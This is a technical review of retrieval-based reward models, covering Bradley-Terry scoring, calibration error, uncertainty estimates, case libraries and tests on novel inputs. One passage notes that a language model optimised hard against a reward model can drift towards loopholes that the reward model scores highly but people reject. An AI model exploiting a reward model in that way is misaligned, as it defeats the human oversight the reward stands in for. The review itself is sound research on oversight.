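# Retrieval-based and nonparametric reward models for calibrated oversight

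## What reward models do and what calibration means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers need one because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses outside RLHF, including picking the best of several candidate answers and filtering machine-written training data.

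Most reward models store everything they learn from people in a fixed set of weights. A retrieval-based, or nonparametric, reward model instead looks up cases that people have already judged and computes its score from them. Researchers hope this will make the model's confidence better match its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and produce scores that a person can check.

### From comparisons to a score

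Raters usually compare answers and don't grade them. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn a pile of such choices into scores, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength of A and B. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes:

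P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A score therefore means very little on its own, because a 4 could be excellent on one reward model and terrible on another.

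Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to known preferences. For each comparison, the loss (the penalty that training reduces) is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points, 0.69 when the two are level, and 1.31 when the chosen answer trails by a point. Lowering the average loss raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

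*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about people behind the formula. The formula assumes that each answer has one true, fixed value, that each rater adds a personal bias to that value, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's older model instead.) The distribution's shape is a minor assumption compared with the single true value, which is a strong one, at least for questions of taste or politics.

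Sun and colleagues also point out that the formula is an odd fit for reward modelling. It suits a sports league or a chatbot leaderboard. They cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The answers a developer cares about are also new ones that no rater has seen. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text rather than store a score for each answer.

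The features come from a language model. As it reads a prompt and an answer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In the standard design Lambert describes, the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) goes through a small linear layer called the reward head. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, writes this head as r = θᵀz, where z is the hidden state and θ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the score r. Training can adjust the language model as well as the head, or leave the language model frozen.

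The other main type is a judging model, a language model that evaluates an answer in words before giving its verdict. The evidence on which type judges better is mixed. Lambert reports that judging models do worse than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues find that judging models usually do better on some reasoning tasks when both types start from the same base model.

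### Calibration

The sigmoid's output also serves as a measure of confidence. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus et al., 2023) defines confidence as the larger of the two win probabilities, so it ranges from 0.5 (a toss-up) to 1. A reward model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on roughly 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain.

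The common yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts, 100 at confidence 0.9 and 100 at confidence 0.6. If 75 verdicts in the first bin and 60 in the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Each bin holds half the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

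Calibration differs from accuracy. The judge in the example is right 135 times out of 200, or 67.5%. If every stated confidence were replaced with 0.675 and the verdicts were left unchanged, the ECE would drop to zero and the accuracy would stay the same. But the judge would be less useful, because nobody could tell the verdicts that are right 75% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this kind of trivially perfect score first among ECE's disadvantages.

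Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by three leaves every ranking, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But an answer that led by one point now leads by three, which raises the predicted probability that it is preferred from 73% to 95%. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, since its purpose is to find the good answers. That is correct for picking answers, but the size of the lead also matters to an overseer deciding which verdicts to trust.

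According to *V-ECE* (2026), the binned estimate of ECE is biased upward and depends on the number of bins. It also shrinks as the test set grows, even when calibration stays the same, so ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are only loosely comparable.

The bigger worry for unfamiliar inputs is that ECE is an average, so it can hide miscalibration on them. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at confidence 0.8 and is right on 70 of 80 familiar cases and 10 of 20 unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy in that bin is 80%, so the calibration gap is zero, even though it was right on only half of the unfamiliar cases.

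### Two reasons to be unsure

A confidence near 0.5 can have two causes. Raters may be evenly split on the pair, and would stay split even if a developer asked more of them. Or the reward model may have seen too little relevant data, in which case more labels would resolve the uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, classifies annotator disagreement as data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. Uncertainty from too little data is called epistemic. His example is a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat. It has trouble with cats because it has seen only one, and more cat pictures would fix this.

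One way to separate disagreement among raters from ignorance is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starts. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard split, in which total variance equals the variance between the models' predictions plus the average variance within each model. Suppose all the models give A a 50% chance in one case, while half give 95% and half give 5% in another. The average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25 in both cases. In the first, all the variance is within the models, which points to real disagreement among raters. In the second, about 0.20 of it is between the models, which points to ignorance. The method can fail because models trained on the same data can agree with each other and all be wrong.

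A single reward head gives one number and no such split. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a reward model fitted to pooled preferences cannot distinguish unanimous raters from evenly divided ones. That seems too strong. If raters are evenly divided over many similar pairs, minimizing the loss makes the two scores nearly equal, and the model predicts a probability near 0.5, as it should. But it can also predict 0.5 when it has seen no relevant data.

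Measuring disagreement directly takes several raters per comparison, and many datasets have only one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four preference datasets that have several, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and replaces the single winner with a soft label based on the spread of annotations. Confidence should then match the share of raters who prefer a response. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the model's confidence in A should be 0.7, even though a majority vote would record A as simply correct. Pavlovic describes a stricter form of calibration that requires this match on every item, which takes many annotations per item.

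### Novel prompts and novel responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and either can be unfamiliar. If its raters saw only cooking and coding questions, a question about maritime salvage is a novel prompt. An answer to a cooking question in a format the raters never saw is a novel response to a familiar prompt. LeVine and colleagues varied the two separately and found that novel responses reduced their reward model's accuracy more than novel prompts did.

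Novel responses are also harder to avoid, because training produces them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the harder a developer optimises a language model against a reward model, the more its answers drift from the ones raters labelled. The language model may arrive at styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the data, where the reward model can give high scores to answers people would reject.

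Valdenegro-Toro calls prediction near the training data interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, where he considers failure almost guaranteed. This is somewhat too pessimistic for reward models. When LeVine and colleagues translated their test texts out of English, accuracy fell but did not collapse. Still, the reward head's output does not indicate when it is extrapolating. The sum θᵀz is defined for every possible z, so the head scores a page of random characters the same way it scores a good essay. It no longer has its training examples, so it cannot compare a new input with them.

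Confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this for classifiers built from ReLU units. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. An input moved far enough in one direction eventually stays within a single piece, where the gap between the scores generally keeps growing and drives the confidence towards 1. The result doesn't carry over directly to reward heads, because modern language models rescale their hidden states, which keeps z from growing without limit. Still, nothing in the head's arithmetic lowers the confidence as the input becomes less like the training data.

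### Keeping the cases

The alternative is to keep the examples. A precedent is a stored prompt and response, along with the judgment people made and sometimes their reason for it. A case library is a searchable collection of precedents.

Searching the precedents depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) gives 768 and 1,024 numbers as common lengths. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the most common way to compare two texts, a single cosine or dot product between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system embeds every precedent once, embeds each new case when it arrives, and fetches the k precedents with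 the highest similarity.

Statisticians would call the reward head parametric and a judge of this kind nonparametric. *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) makes the same distinction between language models that store information in their weights and retrieval-based ones that fetch relevant examples from an external datastore when they are used. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes k-nearest neighbours as perhaps the simplest nonparametric method, since it trains by memorising the dataset. The book also describes the distinction as blurry, because very large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and then behave somewhat like nonparametric models.

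Retrieval-based judges also blur the distinction between parametric and nonparametric reward models. They have no learned set of criteria, but they rely on an embedding model with many fixed weights. That model may place a text unlike its training data near irrelevant precedents.

Where a reward model stores its judgments affects how much compute and storage it needs and how easily it can be updated. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) compared the two approaches in image recognition. Training a linear classifier took 4 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), while computing embeddings for a nearest-neighbour method took 1.5 GPU-hours. The nearest-neighbour method needs more storage with every example, though embeddings for 1.3 million images took up only about 2 gigabytes. New examples can be added without retraining.

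Developers can put precedents to work in more than one way, and can add error bars to any of them:

- A nearest-neighbour score is computed from the labels of the stored cases closest to the new one.
- A judging model given precedents reads the retrieved cases in its prompt and then evaluates the new answer.
- Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled cases to put an interval around the output of any scorer, a reward head included.

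An overseer, a person responsible for an AI system's behaviour, wants a verdict, a confidence that matches how often such verdicts are correct, and a reason that a human can check. Valdenegro-Toro sees some agreement that people need both a confidence and an explanation before they can trust a model. A reward head gives a verdict and a number that may or may not be calibrated, and its only explanation is a list of weights.

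Experiments have yet to settle whether retrieved precedents make a reward model's confidence better calibrated on novel inputs and give people reasons they can check. Precedents could help with both, because the distance to the nearest one roughly indicates how novel a case is, and anyone can read the precedents themselves. But a correct proof and the same proof with one sign flipped have nearly identical embeddings, even though one is right and the other is wrong. A precedent shown beside a verdict also may not be what produced it.

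## Testing on novel inputs, and how trained reward heads fare

To find out whether precedents help, a developer needs to test retrieval against a strong trained reward head. Every method in the test gets the same labelled comparisons and the same encoder (the language model that turns texts into embeddings). If the case library were built from 50,000 fresh judgments and the head were trained on 5,000 old ones, a better result for retrieval would show only that more data helps.

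### Sorting test cases by distance

The next step is to group the test cases into bands by novelty, measured as the distance from each case's embedding to that of the nearest labelled example. For each band, the evaluator then reports the accuracy, the ECE and the share of cases on which the method abstained (withheld a verdict). Either the prompt or the response can be novel without the other, so it is worth grouping the cases separately by each.

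In the earlier example, ECE was misleading because errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases cancelled out, but an average can hide poor calibration even without cancellation. Suppose a test set has 900 near cases, where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.02, and 100 far cases, where they differ by 0.25. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.043. Most developers would be happy with that, even though the judge's confidence is off by 25 percentage points on the far cases.

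The results have to include the share of abstentions because a method can score better by abstaining on hard cases. A judge that answers only the ten easiest of 100 far cases may get all ten right. Two methods are comparable only if they abstain equally often.

Small bands also make ECE noisy. Ten verdicts at confidence 0.8 usually don't include exactly eight correct ones, and their accuracy typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.1. A perfectly calibrated judge could therefore show an ECE near 0.1 on a band of 100 cases split into ten bins. In a band that size, a gap of 0.1 may be noise, though a gap of 0.25 is meaningful.

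Sorting test cases by embedding distance also gives retrieval methods an advantage, because they would naturally use the same distance to the nearest precedent to lower their confidence. And novel cases end up in the near band if their embeddings don't reflect the novelty. Adding test sets that are novel by construction addresses both problems. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the answers from particular language models. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, hold out whole datasets. They train on one collection of helpfulness judgments, test on others, and use no examples from the test collections for training or tuning.

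That last condition should also cover confidence. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, turns a score lead into a confidence with sigmoid(a × lead + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, against 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. This is a good measurement of calibration on familiar cases, but nobody has the labels to fit a and b on novel inputs. A fair test would therefore fit them on near cases only and keep them fixed for the far bands.

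### Uncertainty estimates for trained heads

A plain reward head has no measure of novelty, but developers can add one. *RewardUQ* compares four methods, each of which produces a score r and an uncertainty u. The plausible scores for an answer run from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant that scales the width. The lower bound on the probability that A beats B comes from comparing A's lowest plausible score with B's highest, and the upper bound comes from comparing A's highest with B's lowest.

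- An ensemble of heads trains 20 small neural networks on the same frozen embeddings, each from a different random start. The score is their average and u is their standard deviation.
- A LoRA ensemble does the same with eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of the language model. Each member can therefore process the text differently.
- The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on preferences and takes its score from how much more likely the tuned model is to write an answer than the original. It repeats the calculation 20 times with random parts of the final embedding switched off, and u is the spread.
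- The Bayesian linear head keeps one linear head and calculates how tightly the training data pin down its weights.

An ensemble's scores can vary widely even when its heads agree on how answers compare. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that the heads can settle on different overall levels, because only score differences matter. If one head scores A and B at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 102 and 101, they agree on the difference, but the standard deviation of A's score is about 71. *RewardUQ* addresses this with a training penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Xu and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes both answers as input and outputs only the difference in score.

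The Bayesian linear head is the easiest to follow by hand. Its uncertainty is

u = sqrt(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z is the embedding of the answer to be scored, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in a training comparison. Each comparison makes H larger along the direction in which its two answers differ. The term λI adds a small constant in every direction, so H always has an inverse.

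Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first tracking politeness and the second tracking knowledge of maritime law. The training set has 99 comparisons, and in each one the two answers differ by one unit of politeness and not at all in knowledge of maritime law. With λ = 1, H is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). An answer with z = (1, 0) gets u = sqrt(1/100) = 0.1, while an answer with z = (0, 1) gets u = sqrt(1/1) = 1, which is ten times the uncertainty.

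*RewardUQ* uses β = 0.5 for this method. If A leads B by one point and both answers have u = 0.1, the lead could plausibly be from 0.9 to 1.1, which puts A's chance of winning between 71% and 75%. If both have u = 1, the lead could be from 0 to 2, which puts A's chance of winning between 50% and 88%.

This H contains no labels, and swapping the winner and loser of a comparison leaves it unchanged. So u depends on how well the data cover a direction, not on whether the raters agreed. That makes u a fairly clean measure of epistemic uncertainty, at least for novelty that shows up in z.

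Wide bounds don't change the predicted probability, though. A one-point lead gives 73% whether u is 0.1 or 1, and ECE is computed from that 73%. Xu and colleagues build the uncertainty into the prediction. They replace the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, and divide the predicted lead by sqrt(1 + λ × variance), where λ is now a scaling factor. With λ set to 1 and the variances from the example above (0.01 and 1), a two-point lead gives 88% in the well-covered direction and 80% in the rare one. This model is the more interesting baseline for a test of calibrated confidence, because its confidence can fall on novel inputs without any retrieval.

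Trained reward models can also be updated quickly, as retrieval-based ones can. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over a small subspace of a reward model's weights and update it after every new comparison. Their method matched or beat four common Bayesian alternatives on calibration, though only simulated control tasks were tested, none involving language.

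### What the embedding leaves out

All of these estimates are calculated from an embedding, so they can miss novelty that the embedding doesn't capture. Suppose the encoder had never learned to represent maritime law, so that a question about salvage rights came out as z = (1, 0). The Bayesian head would give it u = 0.1, the same as a polite answer about soup, and more comparisons about politeness would lower u further. An ensemble on frozen embeddings has the same problem, since all 20 heads receive the same z and cannot disagree about something z doesn't contain. LoRA adapters change the encoder, so they might disagree, but they take much more compute to train and run.

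*When Distance Distracts* (2025) measured how far apart preferred and rejected answers lie in a reward model's internal representation. Reasoning pairs were the closest together, and safety and chat pairs were much farther apart. This fits the earlier example of the proof with one sign flipped.

Training a linear head makes the problem worse because the head learns least from pairs that differ in a small but decisive detail. The size of the correction from one comparison is (1 − predicted probability of the right answer) × (distance between the two embeddings), and the embeddings of such pairs are close together. If the head gets two comparisons equally wrong, but the embeddings are 0.1 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other, the first correction is a tenth the size of the second.

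Retrieval would inherit much of this problem, because it searches the same embeddings.

### RewardUQ's results

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of these methods on language. It trained them on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models built on Qwen 3, with up to 8 billion. The two most computationally demanding methods, the LoRA ensemble and dropout, were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* tested all the trained models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

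The main measure was a ranking score that rewards justified confidence. A verdict counts as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers don't overlap. In its simplest form, the score is the share of right verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident. If a judge is confident in 40 of its 80 right verdicts and 5 of its 20 wrong ones, it scores 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The experiments used a version that also gives some weight to overall accuracy.

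The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that leave the language model frozen did much better on the Skywork models, which had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, than on ordinary Qwen 3 models. On the ordinary models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the language model itself.

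A fair test of retrieval needs to use the same encoder for retrieval and the trained head. A head on top of a Skywork encoder benefits from 26 million judgments that are not in the case library, so if retrieval used a generic encoder, the test would mostly compare encoders.

Calibration looked respectable, with ECE on RewardBench typically below 0.10. The settings had been chosen partly to keep ECE under 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data, so some calibration may have been lost on the new benchmark, but the size of any loss can't be calculated from two upper limits. The error of the bounds was mostly below 0.04, but this measure only counts bounds that are too narrow. A judge that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would therefore have zero error, and the ranking score was presumably added to address this.

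The effect of model size is less clear, but larger models don't seem to be reliably better calibrated. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in the larger models, because their confident mistakes decreased more slowly than their confident correct predictions increased. But in the calibration plots for two of the models, the smaller one mostly gave probabilities near 50% and was slightly overconfident when it was confident. The bound error of the ensemble of heads also jumped at 32 billion parameters.

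*RewardUQ* identifies the Bayesian linear head and the ensemble, both on an encoder already tuned for reward modelling, as strong baselines for comparison with retrieval methods. It tested no retrieval methods itself, and because it did not sort its cases by distance, it does not show how well calibrated these baselines are on the far cases.

### Trained heads on unfamiliar data

LeVine and colleagues made the earliest direct measurements of calibration under distribution shift. They took a small 2023 reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. A faithful translation shouldn't change which summary is better, so any drop in performance comes from the reward model or from translation errors. The figures are averages over the three languages.

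| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts improved calibration, while translating the responses made it worse. These results are too old to predict how current models would score, but they show that accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions.

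LeVine and colleagues also garbled the texts by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they garbled the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. When they garbled them heavily, confidence collapsed too and calibration ended up better than on clean text. The original labels may no longer apply to heavily garbled text, since it is hard to say which of two strings of random words is the better summary. Still, the pattern is a good reason to use several bands. Calibration may be worst in the middle, among inputs that look nearly normal, and a simple split into near and far could miss that.

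They then tried to detect the translated texts from the reward model's scores alone. Their detector ranked a translated response as more novel than an English one about 73% of the time, and a translated prompt about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the raw scores contain some information about novelty, but not enough to rely on.

Newer and larger models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on five others. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.5% on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and averaged 69.0% on the other five datasets.

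Some results are much worse than the average. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots, scored 74.1% on Arena and 67.8% on another chat dataset. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, it scored 54.2%, little better than chance. Part of that drop comes from HH-RLHF being a hard dataset, since the same model reached only 70.4% when trained on HH-RLHF itself. The drop due to unfamiliar data is therefore about 16 points rather than 20. The distance-band test needs the same control, one extra head trained on data like the far band, to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

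Lin and colleagues mainly compared ordinary reward heads with implicit reward models, which take their scores from the probabilities of a preference-tuned language model. The two were equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary head was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments, by three points on average. It was also more accurate when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the responses changed (to answers written by a different model). The dropout method in *RewardUQ* relies on an implicit reward, so it may be a poor choice for novel inputs. Lin and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show which type is better calibrated.

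Le and colleagues studied strong reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In one experiment, the strong model beat its weak teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it was trained on but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. They suspect that fine-tuning fits the model's representations to quirks of the training set, and they added a penalty for moving away from the original representations. This usually helped, but even with the penalty, one model that had improved on its own dataset scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another.

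A reward head's accuracy depends on more than how well its training data covers the test cases. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen embeddings, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested all four heads on UltraFeedback. SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, covered the test comparisons best, but the UltraFeedback head was the most accurate because it had learned to put much larger score gaps between good and bad answers. A head can therefore misjudge a case close to its training data if it didn't learn a clear distinction there. The bands should be read as a measure of novelty, not a forecast of accuracy.

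There is less evidence on calibration. Xu and colleagues sorted verdicts on two benchmarks into ten equal groups by uncertainty and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on the model's training data. These results are encouraging because they suggest that trained heads' uncertainty estimates can flag some bad verdicts. But they don't show that the heads are calibrated, since every stated confidence could be too high even if the estimates rank cases correctly by risk.

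*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) comes closer to measuring calibration under a shift. It studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, in this case by estimating the chance that the solution will end up correct. Uncalibrated models consistently overestimated that chance, especially on harder competition problems and when a weaker language model was writing the solution. The paper's own calibration method largely removed the bias. Several standard corrections did poorly on the unfamiliar competition problems, so a correction fitted on familiar cases may not work on unfamiliar ones.

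Most other recent figures each come from a single benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains models to predict a probability for each possible rating of an answer. On RewardBench, its best 32-billion-parameter model reached 90.9% accuracy and an ECE of 5.2%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the baseline. Those ECE figures use three grades of answer (bad, normal and good), so they aren't comparable with *RewardUQ*'s. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which most questions have four candidate answers. More accurate reward models were usually, but not always, better calibrated, so a developer who picks the most accurate head will often get a well-calibrated one, at least on that benchmark.

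### Shortcuts

A head can also fail on novel inputs because it learned the wrong cues in training. *DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on cues that predict the labels in the training data but have little to do with the intended task. In reward models, the usual cues are length, formatting, a confident tone and stock phrases. If raters preferred the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, then until the data changed, a head that only counted words would be right 70% of the time and could even be well calibrated.

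Verhoeven and colleagues worked out which comparisons a reward model memorises and which it can judge without having seen them. They trained the same model on 25 subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 and held out of five. The memorisation score is the probability of a correct verdict when the comparison was in training minus the probability when it was not. A comparison that the model gets right with probability 0.9 after training on it and 0.4 otherwise scores 0.5.

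The first finding is that these models mostly memorised comparisons in which people strongly preferred one answer. Ideally, a model would memorise the hard, disputed comparisons and handle the obvious ones with general rules. The models did better on training comparisons the stronger the human preference was, but on held-out comparisons the strength of the preference made almost no difference except at the extremes. This is a problem for calibration, because the size of the score lead is supposed to reflect how clear the case is.

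The models also learned incidental patterns from how the data were collected. One dataset had answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of particular ones. In the other dataset, they did noticeably worse on unseen comparisons from a group of less educated users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in that group's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members, unlike the other users, had joined in a second round of recruitment.

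On comparisons they hadn't seen, the models used simple rules, preferring longer or more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They could judge complying answers without memorising them but had to memorise the cases where a refusal was better. A reward head like this is therefore especially likely to misjudge a novel request that ought to be refused. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the results are correlations, with just five held-out runs per comparison. A smaller rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

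Benchmarks can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety category, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared. In the Focus category, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten most predictive features involved things like length and formatting. In the category for following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features held up as predictors. A reward model could use the cues that were found, but *UNMASK* did not check whether any model does.

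This may explain an odd result in Thies and colleagues' study. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely in Focus and Safety, and least closely in maths and precise instruction-following. They suggest that this is because answers can be more or less on-topic or safe, while a single error invalidates a proof. But surface cues also reveal the answer in Focus and Safety, so a model could be accurate and calibrated there by relying on those cues. If so, its calibration would not carry over to inputs where the cues favour the wrong answer.

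The distance-band test should therefore include, in every band, comparisons where the better answer is the shorter or plainer one, and report results on them separately. RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style, has a hard subset of roughly this kind. Xu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, scored 46.6% on it, below the 50% expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, scored 78.9%. A case library doesn't automatically prevent these biases, because it stores the same judgments that the reward head picked up its shortcuts from in training. If the longer answer won in most of the precedents, a vote among the nearest ones can also favor length.

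## Building the library of judged cases

A developer can keep some of those biases out of a case library by choosing which cases to include, who judges them and what to record about each one. Most preference datasets record little more than a prompt, two responses and the winner, which isn't enough for a useful precedent.

### What to store

| Field | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Input | Finding similar prompts and measuring how novel a new prompt is |
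| Output | Doing the same for responses, separately |
| Judgment | Computing a score |
| Reason | Checking whether the fact that decided the old case is present in the new one |
| Judge | Correcting for harsh or lenient raters, and deciding whose view prevails |
| Date | Preferring newer decisions, and testing the library on cases that came after it |
| Rule in force | Finding every case to review when the rule changes |

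The original text has to stay in the record alongside its embedding. Embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable, so a developer who changes encoders must embed every case again.

A library for scoring single responses needs ratings or accept/reject verdicts, because a comparison records only that response A beat response B, and both may be terrible.

Recording the reason for each judgment takes raters time, but it helps an overseer tell which other cases the judgment applies to. Suppose a rater rejects an answer about a medicine because the dose is too high for a child. That case is a good precedent for other questions about children, but not for questions about adults. Without the reason, an overseer would have to guess which fact mattered.

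The rule field guards against outdated precedents. Caputo (2026) gives an example from American free-speech law in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judging with aligning AI to human values. The Supreme Court once let the government restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", and later replaced that test with one of "imminent lawless action". A lawyer who finds a case decided under the old test knows to be careful with it. An overseer likewise needs to know when a precedent was decided under an old content policy.

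### The Case Repositories proposal

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, set out a four-step process for collecting cases and started with legal advice.

1. **Seed cases.** They gathered 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from Reddit's legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users sells user data, shows ads and wants a legal strategy.
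2. **Expert dimensions.** Twenty legal experts discussed the cases in six online workshops. They considered five types of reply (a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question) and explained which facts would change their view of what was appropriate. For the game, these included whether any players were children and whether the advertisers collected data too.
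3. **Generated variations.** The language model GPT-4 rewrote a seed case along one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it wrote three versions: they collect no data, they collect it but keep it to themselves, or they share it with the owner.
4. **Public judgments.** Crowd workers rate each of the five replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also fix cases that make no sense, which then go back for judging.

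The third step makes the library grow quickly. If each of the 33 seeds had five dimensions and three variations per dimension, there would be 495 new cases and 2,475 replies to rate, even with one rater per reply. Some of that effort would be wasted, because Feng and colleagues expect cases to make weak precedents when people don't care about the outcome or key details are missing.

One way to divide the work is to have experts decide what should vary and the public decide what is acceptable. This works well for questions of values but much less well for questions of fact, because a crowd worker may approve a confident answer that misstates the law. A developer could instead have experts judge factual accuracy and the public judge acceptability, and record each judge's qualifications.

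*Case Repositories* is a proposal with worked examples. Feng and colleagues report no results from the public ratings, and they did not test whether the repository improves a model's judgments.

### Cases or principles

The main alternative to collecting judged cases is to write down principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges outputs against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace human ratings in training. This takes far less human labour than collecting thousands of cases.

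Caputo objects to principles mainly because they are vague. Anthropic's researchers tried a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and it worked surprisingly well. But they acknowledged that it leaves the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" means. Judged cases narrow the possible meanings by showing what people decided in particular situations. Feng and colleagues point out that a repository of cases is also portable, because it isn't trained into any one model.

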